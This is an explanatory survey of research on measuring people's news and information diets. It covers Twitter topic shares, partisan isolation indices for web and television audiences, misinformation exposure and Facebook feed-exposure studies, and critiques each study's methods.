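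Eminente and colleagues added up the estimates for all the non-white groups and compared the total with census data. They counted an answer as an overestimate if it exceeded the census figure by more than a tenth of that figure. Where people of colour were 40% of the population, for instance, anything above 44% was an overestimate.

Nationally, 53% of white respondents and 63% of people of colour overestimated. For neighbourhoods, the figures were 37% and 48%. The table shows how overestimation among white respondents varied with their contacts and media habits. Each number is the difference between two groups in percentage points, like a cultivation differential.

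| Groups compared (white respondents) | Neighbourhood | City | State | Nation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some people of colour in social circle, minus none | +11 | +13 | +4 | −2 |
| Over half of news perceived as about people of colour, minus less than half | +3 | +8 | +10 | +28 |
| News several times a day, minus infrequently | −1 | −12 | −4 | −15 |
| Social media several times a day, minus infrequently | +15 | +4 | +17 | +16 |

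Contact matters most for places people know first-hand, while perceived news coverage matters most for the nation, which nobody can observe directly. This fits social sampling theory, in which people treat their acquaintances as a sample of the population but rely on them less when they seem unrepresentative.

Frequent news readers overestimated less often, but people who perceived more news about people of colour overestimated more often. A measure of total hours would miss that the amount of news and its make-up can be related to error in opposite directions. The result for social media is less consistent. Among people of colour, 65% of frequent users overestimated the national share, compared with 69% of infrequent users.

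Many of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Eminente and colleagues report very low p-values for nearly all of them, but they calculated these by comparing 1,000 computer-generated resamples per group, not the respondents themselves. Researchers can generate any number of resamples, and with enough of them even a tiny difference gives a low p-value. Even if a comparison divided all 544 white respondents into two equal groups, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8 points. The 28-point difference for news coverage is well outside that margin, but the 4-point differences are within it.

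Gerbner's team coded television's content but did not record which programmes its respondents watched, whereas Eminente and colleagues asked about each respondent's news but did not examine it. The 28 points may therefore partly reflect how respondents remember their news. Someone who believes the country has a very large non-white population may also remember seeing more non-white people in the news, even if their news was no different from anyone else's. The study took place at one point in time, so it cannot separate this from an effect of the news, and its authors make no causal claim.

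### Why mistaken beliefs are weak evidence of a distorted diet

People misjudge proportions even when the media have nothing to do with it, so an inflated estimate does not by itself show that a person's information inflated it. Researchers may still be tempted to use errors in belief as an indirect measure of distortion, because surveys of belief are cheap and records of what people watched or read are scarce.

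People misjudge the sizes of groups partly because they tend to avoid extreme answers when unsure of a percentage. This raises their estimates of small groups and lowers their estimates of large ones, the same pattern as in Lichtenstein's study of causes of death. Guay and colleagues argued in 2025 that such habits of thought explain why people overestimate minorities so much.

Eminente and colleagues cite a survey in which Americans put the Asian share of the population at 29%, when it was 6%, and the black share at 41%, when it was 12%. People with a perfectly accurate information diet who hedged by answering halfway between the true figure and 50% would say 28% for Asian Americans and 31% for black Americans. Hedging alone would therefore account for almost the whole error in the first case, and leave 10 points in the second for news, personal contact or anything else to explain.

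The halfway rule is only an illustration, and a different amount of hedging would leave a different amount of error to explain. To use beliefs as evidence, an analyst would first have to estimate the hedging from questions on which the media are unlikely to mislead anyone, and then test whether the remaining error varies with what people read and watch.

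## Twitter diets compared with a printed newspaper

Kulshrestha and colleagues measured information diets directly instead of inferring them from beliefs. They compared the topics of the tweets that individual Twitter users received in December 2014 with the topics in printed newspapers. Their findings about Twitter are now dated, partly because Twitter has dropped the "Discover" tab whose recommendations they tested. *Whats-My-Info-Diet*, the public web tool they built at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, no longer works because Twitter has restricted data collection since 2023. The method can still serve as a direct template for a personal distortion score, since anyone with a record of what a person received or read can repeat it.

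### Giving each tweet a topic

Tweets are short and informal, so software of the time classified them badly from their words alone. Kulshrestha and colleagues therefore looked at who had posted them. They classified hashtags and links, calling both "keywords". They could ignore tweets with neither, because crowd workers judged 96% of a sample of 500 such tweets to be about no particular topic.

The method has five steps:

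1. Find experts on each of 18 topics, which range from politics and law to the paranormal. Twitter users could file accounts under named lists, so an account that many people had filed under "music" or "singers" counted as an expert on entertainment. This produced 771,000 experts.
2. For each keyword, find the experts who posted it. If there are fewer than ten, leave the keyword without a topic.
3. For each topic, calculate the share of those experts who belong to it, and divide by the total number of experts on that topic.
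4. Give the keyword the topic with the highest result.
5. Count each tweet as one unit and divide it equally among its keywords. A tweet with the hashtags #vegan, #diet and #health counts as one-third food and two-thirds health.

The division in the third step keeps hashtags from always being assigned to topics with many experts. Suppose 60% of the experts who post a hashtag are entertainment experts and 20% are science experts, but there are 60,000 entertainment experts in total and 5,000 science experts. The hashtag is then assigned to science, although three times as many entertainment experts posted it.

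### Three newspapers as a reference

As a reference, Kulshrestha and colleagues collected three days of print editions of the New York Times, the Washington Post and The Economist. Five crowd workers read each article, and the majority decided its topic. The published percentages correspond to 373, 208 and 271 articles.

| Topic | New York Times | Washington Post | The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|
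| Politics and law | 29.5% | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Sports | 15.0% | 9.6% | 1.1% |
| Entertainment | 12.3% | 13.9% | 1.5% |
| Business and finance | 7.5% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| Health and fitness | 6.2% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Environment | 3.5% | 1.0% | 7.0% |
| The other twelve topics | 26.0% | 24.0% | 24.4% |

The distances between the papers give a scale for judging how far a person is from any one of them. Calculated from all 18 shares, the JS divergence is 0.07 between the Times and the Post, 0.16 between the Times and The Economist, and 0.18 between the Post and The Economist. A user who scores 0.16 against the Times is therefore no further from it than someone who receives every article in The Economist.

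The smallest of these distances, 0.07, is partly due to the small sample. Over half of it comes from five topics, such as arts and crafts, on which one of the two papers published nothing in those three days. Even if both papers had the same long-run mix of topics, samples of this size would differ by about 0.02 by chance. A stable reference would require several weeks of editions.

Choosing a newspaper for the comparison also implies a judgement about what people ought to receive. Kulshrestha (2018) extends the study in a doctoral thesis, *Quantifying & Characterizing Information Diets of Social Media Users*, which calls the information diet a purely descriptive measure and leaves it to others to define a good one. But the 2015 paper describes departures from the newspaper as "imbalances" and says that recommendations "mitigate" them. Those words make sense only if a newspaper's mix is worth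 moving towards. Editors try to cover a range of subjects, which is a reason to think it is, but the editors of The Economist and the New York Times clearly aim for different ranges.

### How labelling errors change the distance

To test the labels, Kulshrestha and colleagues showed crowd workers a hashtag, twenty tweets containing it and the topic that their method had chosen. The workers judged the topic relevant for only 59% of popular hashtags and 50% of random ones. AlchemyAPI, a commercial text-analysis program, did worse overall. It scored 44% and 51%, and it found a topic for only 22.5% of the popular hashtags, compared with 98% for the new method.

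People labelled the newspaper articles and an algorithm labelled the tweets, so the algorithm's errors affect only the Twitter side of the comparison. Suppose 59% of its labels are right and the errors are spread evenly over the other 17 topics. A user whose tweets matched the Times exactly would then score about 0.05 instead of 0, which is most of the distance between the Times and the Post. A user who received only politics would score about 0.15 instead of 0.50, and would appear slightly closer to the Times than The Economist is. Random errors make every diet look more evenly mixed, which overstates the distortion in ordinary diets and greatly understates it in extreme ones.

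Real errors are not spread evenly across topics. Kulshrestha reports in the thesis that the method works poorly on hashtags that everyone uses. Crowd workers put #merrychristmas and similar hashtags under religion, but the algorithm put them under topics such as entertainment and food, depending on which experts happened to be most active. Errors that favour one topic can make a diet look narrower than it is. The study took place in December, so some of what was counted as entertainment in users' diets may have been Christmas greetings.

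Someone building a score today could label the reference and the diet with the same method. A diet identical to the newspaper would then score 0 again, but extreme diets would still score too low. Correcting those scores requires a hand-checked sample to measure how often the method mistakes each topic for each of the others. Allowing an item to count toward several topics also helps. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), a study of news readers and AI search, estimates shares of 58 topics for each article, so a story about hospital budgets can count partly as politics and partly as health.

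### What 500 users received

Kulshrestha and colleagues randomly chose 500 users who followed at least twenty accounts, and counted every tweet each user received from those accounts during the month. For 80% of users, one or two topics made up more than half of their diet. Entertainment was the largest topic for about half the users, followed by sports and politics.

The 80% figure is weak evidence of narrow diets, because two of the three newspapers would also meet the criterion. Politics and entertainment make up 51% of the articles in the Washington Post, and politics and business make up 63% of those in The Economist. Only the New York Times, at 45%, falls below half. Kulshrestha and colleagues give better evidence in the slides for their conference talk, where they report that a single topic made up more than half of the diet for more than half of the users. No topic reaches 38% in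 any of the three newspapers.

The comparison is also uneven, because it sets one person's tweets against everything a newspaper printed, and few people read a whole newspaper. A Times subscriber who reads little besides the sports pages may have a diet much like that of someone who follows @NYTSports, the paper's sports account. Sports made up 67% of that account's output, compared with 15% in print. Kulshrestha and colleagues call this division into specialised accounts "unbundling". It makes a reader's choices easier to see, but it does not prove that people read more broadly when the subjects came in one bundle. To test that, a researcher would need to know which articles newspaper subscribers read.

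Following newspapers on Twitter does not seem to give people the variety of a printed newspaper. *Social Media and Information Consumption Diversity* found that followers of mainstream media received more information than randomly chosen users, but that it was consistently less diverse.

Kulshrestha and colleagues also had a random 1% sample of all tweets, which could serve as a second reference. Entertainment made up 39% of the sample, about three times its share in the New York Times. A user whose diet was also 39% entertainment would differ widely from the newspaper on that topic but match the Twitter sample. The extra entertainment would then come from what people post on Twitter rather than from the user's choice of whom to follow.

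### Fifteen accounts that copied real users

Twitter showed each user's recommendations only to that user. To collect them, Kulshrestha and colleagues created 15 test accounts, each following the same accounts as a randomly chosen real user. The test accounts had the same language and location settings and never posted or liked anything, so the main difference between them was whom they followed. For a week, the researchers recorded the recommendations every half hour and kept the top ten.

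They also ran pairs of identical accounts to see how much the recommendations varied by chance. About 80% of the recommended tweets were the same for both accounts in a pair. The rest differed by chance, but the mix of topics hardly changed. Any study of a personalised feed should include this check, since without it a researcher can mistake randomness for personalisation.

The KL divergence between the recommended diet and the diet received from followed accounts ranged from 0.043 to 0.893, though the thesis gives the maximum as 0.831. The account with the closest match followed 977 others and received mostly politics, business and science. The account with the worst match followed 84 others and received a lot about cars and the environment, but its recommendations contained more politics, religion and science.

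Most of these gaps are modest compared with the gap between two print publications. The KL divergence of The Economist from the New York Times is 0.62 with base-2 logarithms and 0.43 with natural ones. Kulshrestha and colleagues do not state which base they used, but on the figures in the thesis, only one or two of the 15 accounts had a larger gap than The Economist did.

They then averaged each account's two diets into a "combined" diet, assuming that a user pays equal attention to both. For all 15 accounts, the combined diet was closer to the New York Times than the received diet was. In the thesis, Kulshrestha finds the same with the 1% sample as the reference. Both works conclude that recommendations made diets more balanced, contrary to the fear that they trap people in a filter bubble.

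The 15 out of 15 result is weaker support for this conclusion than it seems, because averaging two different diets tends to bring the result closer to almost any reference. For example, a user whose diet is 80% politics and 20% health has a KL divergence of 0.28 bits from a reference that is half of each. Recommendations that were 10% politics and 90% health would diverge even more, at 0.53 bits. The average of the two diets is 45% politics and 55% health, which diverges by less than 0.01 bits. A recommender that sent everyone an extreme diet could therefore appear to restore balance by this test, provided that diet was extreme in a different direction from the user's own.

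A fairer test would measure the distance between the recommended diet alone and the newspaper, which neither work reports. The other evidence has a similar weakness. Kulshrestha and colleagues show that each account's three largest received topics took a smaller share of its recommendations. But they chose those topics for their size in the received diet, so the topics' share would probably be smaller in any different diet, even an equally narrow one. Popular subjects did reach people with specialised interests, since every account's recommendations contained at least 9% politics, 6% sports and 5% entertainment, whatever the account followed.

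Every recommended diet contained some fashion, but the three days of the New York Times contained none, so the KL divergence of each combined diet would be infinite with the newspaper as the reference. Kulshrestha and colleagues must have smoothed the shares, dropped the topic or reversed the order of the two distributions, but they do not say which.

The test accounts worked because over 98% of the recommended tweets came from accounts that the user followed, or from accounts that those accounts followed. Copying the user's follow list therefore reproduced most of what the system used. This would not be enough for systems that learn from what people click or watch, so Kulshrestha suggests that volunteers install a browser extension that records their own recommendations, which also removes the need to imitate users.

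### What the topic shares leave out

Kulshrestha and colleagues kept only the top ten recommendations because nobody could read the 708 that an account received on average in each half-hourly snapshot. They set no such limit on tweets from followed accounts, although the same reasoning applies. A study cited in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that people saw an average of 30 tweets in a session. Counting every received tweet gives an account that posts a hundred times a day a hundred times the weight of a friend who posts once, even if the user scrolls past that account's tweets and always reads the friend's. What users actually read could therefore be narrower or broader than the 80% figure suggests. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* comes closer to measuring consumption by counting the articles that people opened and the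 AI answers they were shown.

Topic shares don't measure viewpoint or falsehood. Two people whose diets are each 30% politics can have identical scores even if they get their politics from opposite camps. In their slides, Kulshrestha and colleagues name viewpoints and sources as further dimensions of a diet. Topics are still needed alongside sources, because a diet can look balanced by outlet while leaving out whole subjects. *A political cartography of news sharing* (2025), a study of German news on Twitter, found that people with different politics shared different parts of the same outlet's reporting. For example, users left of centre shared one outlet's environmental stories more often than others did.

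The same method works with countries in place of topics. In the thesis, Kulshrestha traced 41 million tweets from a week in 2009 to the countries where their senders lived. On average, 62% of the tweets that a country's users received came from that country. The figure was 84% in Japan, 80% in the United States and 11% in Indonesia. A Japanese and an Indonesian user could therefore both match the New York Times's mix of topics, while one received mostly domestic tweets and the other mostly foreign ones.

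## Partisan audiences on the web and television

Researchers compare what conservatives and liberals read and watch to find out whether people get their political news from opposing political sides, which topic shares do not show. The reference is therefore other people's diets, so a reader's score can change because other people changed their habits, even if the reader did not.

### The isolation index

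Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, adapted an index that social scientists use to measure racial segregation. They began with each outlet's audience. An outlet's **conservative share** is the percentage of conservatives among its conservative and liberal visitors, leaving out people who call themselves middle of the road. A person's **conservative exposure** is the average conservative share of the outlets that person visits. The **isolation index** is the average conservative exposure of conservatives minus that of liberals:

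S = Σ (cⱼ / C) sⱼ − Σ (lⱼ / L) sⱼ

Here cⱼ and lⱼ are the numbers of visits that conservatives and liberals make to outlet j, C and L are the two groups' total visits, and sⱼ = cⱼ / (cⱼ + lⱼ) is the outlet's conservative share.

Suppose 100 conservatives and 100 liberals each visit one of two sites. Site A gets 80 conservatives and 20 liberals, and site B gets 20 conservatives and 80 liberals. The conservatives' average exposure is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the liberals' is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The isolation index is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, or 36 points. It would be 0 if both sites had the same mix of visitors, and 1 if the two groups never used the same site.

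The index describes groups, not individuals. It would also be 0.36 if all conservatives made four-fifths of their visits to site A and the rest to site B, and all liberals did the reverse. Everyone would then have a mixed diet, whereas everyone in the original example used a single site.

### Online news, other media and personal contact

Gentzkow and Shapiro calculated the index for visits to 119 American news and opinion sites in 2009. They calculated it for offline media from surveys in 2007 and 2008, and for personal contact mainly from a 2006 survey that asked people about the politics of their relatives, colleagues, neighbours and friends.

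| Setting | Isolation index (points) |
|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 1.8 |
| Magazines | 2.9 |
| Cable television news | 3.3 |
| Local newspapers | 4.1 |
| Random residents of the same county | 5.9 |
| **Online news** | **7.5** |
| Random residents of the same postal (ZIP) code | 9.4 |
| National newspapers | 10.4 |
| Clubs, schools and places of worship | 14.5 |
| Work | 16.8 |
| Neighbourhood | 18.7 |
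| Family | 24.3 |
| People the respondent trusts | 30.3 |

In a later summary, Gentzkow gives higher figures for magazines (4.7) and local newspapers (4.8) but the same figure for online news.

The 7.5 points are the difference between average exposures of 60.6% for conservatives and 53.1% for liberals. Someone who read only usatoday.com would have had about the same exposure as the average conservative, and someone who read only cnn.com about the same as the average liberal. Extreme diets were rare. A person who read only foxnews.com would have had a more conservative diet than 99% of online news readers.

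Whether a reader is to the left or right on this scale depends on the comparison group. Someone who reads only usatoday.com has an exposure of 60%. That is to the right of the average online news reader (57%) but to the left of the adult population, because 67% of American adults who described themselves as either conservative or liberal chose conservative.

Gentzkow and Shapiro give two reasons for the low index online. Yahoo! News, AOL News, msnbc.com and cnn.com received more than half of all visits, and their audiences were fairly mixed. People who visited sites with extreme audiences also tended to read a lot of other news. For example, visitors to Stormfront, a white-nationalist forum, were twice as likely as visitors to Yahoo! News to go to nytimes.com in the same month.

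The comparison with personal contact is less reliable. For websites, Gentzkow and Shapiro included visitors who called themselves only "somewhat" conservative or liberal. The survey on personal contact asked respondents to count only the people they were fairly sure had strong views. People with strong views are probably more likely to associate with people who agree with them, and respondents may wrongly assume that the people they trust share their views. Both would raise the figures for family and friends.

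*The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025) uses public voter files to calculate how isolated 180 million American voters are among supporters of their own party where they live. It compares this with the Twitter networks of the voters who could be matched to an account. These records don't depend on people's memory, but a Twitter network shows whom a person is connected to, not what that person reads.

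The result for online news also depends on how visits are counted. Gentzkow and Shapiro counted each person once per site per day. When they gave every user equal weight, however often they visited, the index fell from 7.5 to about 5.3. Counting each person once a month lowered it further, to 3.2, while counting every minute raised it to 10.8. One would expect this pattern if people spend longer on sites that suit their politics.

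They found no evidence that online separation was growing. Their estimates were 14.3 points for 2004, 12.0 for 2007 and 7.5 for 2009. But the data for the earlier years left out Yahoo! News and AOL News, and without those two sites the 2009 figure is 11.3. Most of the apparent fall may therefore come from the change in data. In *Social media and political polarization* (2020), a brief for the Swedish research institute SNS, one of the two economists still said echo chambers were overstated, but expected digital media to have more political influence in future.

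### How social media and search affect separation

*Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption* (Flaxman, Goel and Rao, 2016) looked at how readers reached each article. It used browsing records from March to May 2013 that users of Microsoft's Bing Toolbar had agreed to share. The main analysis covers only the 50,000 or so of 1.2 million users (4%) who had read at least ten substantive news articles and two opinion pieces in that time.

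Flaxman and colleagues scored each outlet by the estimated share of its readers who had voted Republican in the last presidential election. Among the twenty most popular outlets, the scores ran from 0.30 for the BBC to 0.61 for Newsmax. Each article received its outlet's score, and each reader's position was the average score of the articles they read. Separation is the typical distance between the positions of two randomly chosen readers, calculated as the square root of the average squared distance.

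| Route to the article | Separation, news reports | Separation, opinion pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Direct visit to the outlet | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Social media and web-based email | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Search engine | 0.12 | 0.20 |

For scale, ABC News and Fox News are 0.11 apart. Readers were further apart when they arrived through social media or search than when they went directly to an outlet, especially for opinion pieces. Yet they also read more from the opposite side through these channels.

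Both can happen because a diet's average and its variety can change independently. Suppose one person reads only CNN (0.42) and another reads only NBC News (0.50). They are 0.08 apart, and neither reads anything from the other's outlet. Now suppose both start following links on social media. The first reads four articles from the Huffington Post (0.35) for every one from Fox News (0.59), and the second does the reverse. Their averages become 0.40 and 0.54, which are 0.14 apart, but a fifth of each diet now comes from the other person's preferred outlet.

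Such contact was rare in the actual data. Flaxman and colleagues classed the third of outlets with the lowest scores as left-leaning and the third with the highest scores as right-leaning. Of the articles a person read from these two groups, fewer than 20% on average came from the person's less preferred side, however the person reached them. For readers away from the political centre, the figure was below 5%.

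Social media and search were too small a part of these readers' diets to explain this. Direct visits accounted for 79% of the news reports they read, and 78% of readers got most of their news from a single outlet. Only about one in 300 clicks on Facebook links led to a substantive news article. These figures are from 2013 and exclude reading on phones, so they are weak evidence about people who now get their news mainly from social media.

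The browsing records also can't show why search separated readers. The search engine may have personalised the ranking, readers may have picked familiar outlets from identical results, or they may have used different search terms. Someone who types "obamacare" can get different results from someone who types "health care reform", even without personalisation.

### Counting sites instead of political leanings

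Search does better than social media when researchers measure the range of sites people reach. Nikolov, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Online Filter Bubbles*, analysed web traffic from more than 100,000 people at Indiana University between 2006 and 2010. They calculated the entropy of the sites people reached from search engines, social media and email. Entropy tends to rise with the number of clicks, so they compared samples of equal size. Clicks from social media led to a clearly narrower range of sites than clicks from search, both for news and overall.

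The published version of the study, *Measuring online social bubbles* (2015), illustrates the difference with fifty links from each of two people. The search user's clicks had an entropy of 5.1 bits, as if spread evenly over about 34 sites, while the Twitter user's links had an entropy of 3.1 bits, as if spread evenly over about 9. The comparison is rough because the Twitter figure counts links the person shared rather than opened.

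The university data did not identify users, so the main result describes everyone's clicks together. A group can look diverse even if each member always visits the same site, as long as different members choose different sites. Nikolov, Lalmas and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Biases in Online Information Exposure*, avoided this problem by drawing samples of individual users from the browsing records of 10.5 million people who had installed Yahoo's toolbar. For each sampled user and platform, they calculated

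1 − H / log |D|

where H is the entropy of the sites reached and |D| is the number of sites in the data. A higher score means a narrower diet. But the data contained 33.7 million sites, and a person who clicked on a hundred links and never visited the same site twice would still score about 0.73. The differences between platforms are therefore more informative than the scores themselves. Social media again led to a narrower range of sites than search. For news sites alone, the platforms differed less in how strongly they favoured popular sites.

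This is consistent with the finding that readers who arrived through search were the furthest apart politically, because a person can read many different sites and still have a politically one-sided diet, for example by reading opinion pieces on thirty conservative sites.

### Partisan diets on television

Studies of browsing leave out television, from which Americans get far more of their news. *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* (Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2022) used two panels from the audience-measurement company Nielsen for 2016 to 2019. One recorded the television viewing of about 85,000 people in an average month, and the other the computer browsing of about 60,000.

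The study classified a person's diet as partisan in a given month if at least half of their news time went to outlets on one side. A stricter version required three-quarters. The study also used a broad and a narrow list of partisan outlets. On television, the broad list had CNN and MSNBC on the left and Fox News on the right, while the narrow list left out CNN. Online, the broad list included sites more partisan than theguardian.com on the left and foxnews.com on the right, while the narrow list used slate.com and breitbart.com as the cutoffs.

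The table shows the average monthly share of all American adults with a partisan diet.

| Definition | Television, left | Television, right | Web, left | Web, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad list, half of news time | 8.7% | 8.4% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Broad list, three-quarters | 5.9% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Narrow list, half of news time | 3.6% | 8.4% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Narrow list, three-quarters | 2.1% | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

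On the loosest definition, 17% of Americans had a partisan television diet and 4% had a partisan web diet. Up to half of these people's news could still come from elsewhere, so they did not necessarily see only one side. On the strictest definition, the figures were 8.6% and 1%. Partisan diets are much more common on television than on the web in every row. Whether the American left and right are equally affected depends almost entirely on how one classifies CNN.

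Muise and colleagues analysed the television and web panels separately, so someone with a partisan television diet may have read more balanced news online. The web panel also left out browsing on phones.

Partisan diets did not usually last. About a quarter of people with a partisan television diet still had one six months later, compared with about one in twenty of those with a partisan web diet. By this measure, about 4% of Americans were in a television echo chamber that lasted at least six months. The method probably exaggerates how often people leave, because someone whose partisan share falls from 51% to 49% counts as having left.

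Gentzkow and Shapiro had found cable news less divided than online news, which seems to conflict with these results. But their index compares the audiences within one medium, regardless of how many people use it, while Muise and colleagues counted people as a share of all adults. Gentzkow and Shapiro also converted hours of viewing into days and capped the total at seven, so a person who watched Fox News for 35 hours a week counted the same as one who watched for seven hours. Muise and colleagues used minutes instead. Cable audiences may also have moved further apart between 2008 and 2016.

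*Media Fragmentation Analysis*, a research summary that covers the same work, describes the broadcast television networks as a relatively widely shared source of information that is shrinking as people stop following the news. Muise and colleagues found that broadcast news lost proportionally more of its audience than MSNBC or Fox News did. Partisan viewers therefore made up a growing share of the television news audience, even as the total audience fell.

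### A more varied diet can contain more unreliable news

In *The puzzle of misinformation*, Zhou, Yang and González-Bailón (2023) studied about 140,000 Americans whose computer browsing Nielsen recorded in 2018. They found that people with more varied news diets saw more misinformation.

Zhou and colleagues identified 504 unreliable sites that the panel had visited, using an earlier list of misinformation sites and credibility ratings from the company NewsGuard. About 79% of people visited none of these sites, and 1% of people made 65% of all visits to the sites' pages. To measure variety, the researchers gave each outlet a score from −38.5 (most liberal) to +38.5 (most conservative) and calculated the average distance between all pairs of news pages that a person opened in a month.

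The number of reliable news pages people read was the strongest predictor of how many unreliable pages they saw. Among people who read equal amounts of news, those with more politically varied diets also saw more unreliable pages. This was true of both liberals and conservatives. The same person also visited more unreliable pages in months when their diet became more varied.

Part of the link between reading unreliable sites and variety may be automatic. Suppose a person reads ten pages, nine from outlets that score 0 and one from an unreliable site that scores 30. If the unreliable page counts towards variety, it alone raises the average distance between pairs of pages from 0 to 6. To rule this out, an analyst would have to calculate variety from reliable outlets only.

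The results also concern the number of unreliable pages people read and the time they spent on them, not the share of their diet those pages made up. Someone who reads 200 news pages, five of them unreliable, sees more unreliable pages than someone who reads ten, one of them unreliable, but the share is 2.5% for the first reader and 10% for the second. Zhou and colleagues call the heavier readers "better informed" because of what they read, without testing what they knew. They also judged whole sites, not individual pages, so some of the "unreliable" pages may have been accurate.

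Even so, the study gives a good reason not to treat diversity as a sign of accuracy. Someone who follows advice to read across the political spectrum could visit more unreliable sites while their diversity score improves.

### What an outlet's audience hides

Scoring an outlet by its audience spares researchers from judging millions of articles, but it treats everything in the outlet as identical. Suppose that all visitors use the same newspaper site, but conservatives read only its editorials and liberals read only its foreign news. The isolation index is 0 when calculated by outlet and 1 when calculated by article. Conversely, if two outlets with opposite audiences print the same news agency report, their readers look completely separate although they have read the same words.

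Gentzkow and Shapiro tried to check this using days when a single event dominated the news. Most people presumably read about that event, so they had less room to choose different subjects within an outlet. If that kind of choice normally hid a lot of separation, the index should have risen. Instead, it was below average on the days of the 2008 presidential election and the 2007 Virginia Tech shootings. This is mildly reassuring, but conservatives and liberals could still have read different articles about the same event. The German study of news on Twitter found that people do choose differently within an outlet, at least when they share articles.

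Outlet scores can also make individual diets look more uniform than they are. In the study by Flaxman and colleagues, a person who read conservative and liberal columnists in the same newspaper would have shown no political variety. Since most readers in the study relied mainly on one outlet, some of the one-sidedness comes from the scoring. Flaxman and colleagues suspect that few people read against an outlet's general leaning, but their data could not confirm it.

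An audience score can also depend on where readers live. Flaxman and colleagues inferred an outlet's politics from its popularity in Republican and Democratic counties. Their right-leaning group includes Breitbart, but also the Fort Worth Star-Telegram and the Salt Lake Tribune, which are local newspapers from historically conservative areas. Someone in Salt Lake City who reads the local paper therefore appears to prefer conservative news.

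The Wall Street Journal's measured slant depends heavily on the method. Flaxman and colleagues gave its website a score of 0.39, placing it to the left of CNN. In the survey that Gentzkow and Shapiro used, 68% of the print edition's conservative and liberal readers were conservative, about the same share as in the population. The two measures cover different dates and editions, but the Journal may also have many conservative readers in cities that vote Democratic. Flaxman and colleagues' main results did not change when they left the Journal out. But for someone who reads little else, the method would determine whether their diet counts as left-leaning or typical of the country.

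Zhou and colleagues mainly used scores based on content, and their results were similar when they switched to audience-based scores. The company Ad Fontes scores each outlet by asking a politically balanced panel to rate a sample of the outlet's articles. Content-based scores do not change when an outlet's audience changes, but like audience-based scores, they give every article in an outlet the same score.

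All of these panels are American, and two-sided scores suit a country with two main parties. In a country with five parties, an analyst could calculate the isolation index for each party's supporters against everyone else. One party's supporters could be isolated while the other four groups shared most of their news.

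## Facebook: what friends share, what the feed shows, what people click

Facebook records what a user's friends share, what the ranking system shows the user and what the user clicks on. Researchers can compare each stage with the one before to find where articles from the other political side are lost. Browsing records can't show this because they contain only the pages people opened.

Facebook researchers Bakshy, Messing and Adamic made the first such comparison in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015). They studied 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles, over six months from July 2014. A program classified about 13% of 7 million shared links as "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, and the rest as "soft" content, such as sport and entertainment. The researchers kept the 226,000 hard-news links that at least 20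 users with a stated ideology had shared.

Each link's score is the average politics of the people who shared it, on a scale from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). If three liberals (−1 each), a moderate (0) and a conservative (+1) share an article, it scores −0.4. Averaged over whole sites, the scores were +0.80 for Fox News and −0.65 for the Huffington Post. An article's score may not match its content. For example, a Fox News article counts as liberal if liberals share it to mock it.

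### Where opposing news drops out

The table shows the percentage of hard news that came from the opposing side at each stage. The figures are from *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (2015), a blog post by the same researchers. In the journal article, the share among friends' links is one percentage point higher for both groups.

| Stage | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Links from random users | 45% | 40% |
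| Links shared by friends | 23% | 34% |
| Links seen in the feed | 22% | 33% |
| Links clicked | 20% | 29% |

Friends made the largest difference, especially for liberals, who lost 22 points at that stage, compared with six for conservatives. The typical liberal and conservative had similar proportions of friends from the other side (20% and 18%), so the gap between the two groups must depend partly on which friends shared news and how much they shared.

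The feed showed users only about a quarter of the hard news their friends shared, 903 million of 3.8 billion possible views, yet it barely changed the political mix. Liberals were 8% less likely to see an opposing article that a friend had shared than an agreeing one, and conservatives were 5% less likely. These figures combine the effects of ranking and of how far people scrolled. Once an article was on the screen, liberals were 6% less likely to click on it if it came from the other side, and conservatives 17% less likely. (A summary that the journal printed with the article gives 15% for the feed and 70% for clicks, which doesn't match the article's own results.)

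Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limited exposure to opposing views more than algorithms did. Their figures support this for conservatives but not for liberals, for whom the feed's effect (8%) is slightly larger than that of clicks (6%). The click figures adjust for a link's position in the feed, because people click less on links further down. Ranking sets that position, so it also affects clicks, and neither percentage includes that effect.

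The feed's effect is small enough for minor differences in reporting to matter. For liberals and conservatives together, opposing articles made up 29.5% of the hard news that friends shared. They made up 28.5% of the feed according to the blog post and 28.9% according to Facebook's announcement, a drop of either 1.0 or 0.6 percentage points.

### Who took part, and who paid

Most Facebook users don't state their politics, and those who do may differ from the rest. The blog post says that 9% of American users stated theirs. *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), by the same researchers, gives 25% of active adults. The two percentages are presumably based on different definitions of a user, since 10.1 million is 25% of about 40 million people but 9% of about 112 million. Men were more likely than women to state their politics (31% against 22%), and frequent users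 more likely than others.

The researchers replied that people with clear political views are a sensible group to study because worries about echo chambers mostly concern them. They did not claim that the results applied to everyone. In a preliminary analysis, users with weaker stated leanings had more opposing content at every stage, so figures for the whole population would probably show less separation.

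All three authors worked for Facebook, which also funded the study. They stated that the company placed no restrictions on the study's design or publication beyond its data policy and ethics review, and they published code and summary data. Other researchers could use these to check the calculations, but could not examine individual users' feeds.

In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), Messing, who later left the company, accepted the further criticism that the contrast between choice and algorithms had ignored the systems that recommend friends. If Facebook suggests mostly like-minded people and a user befriends them, the 2015 method attributes the resulting lack of opposing news to the user's friends, even though an algorithm helped choose them.

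### The 2020 election studies

Meta, Facebook's parent company, worked with outside academics on a series of studies around the 2020 US election. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, took no payment from Meta, and registered their plans before the data were available.

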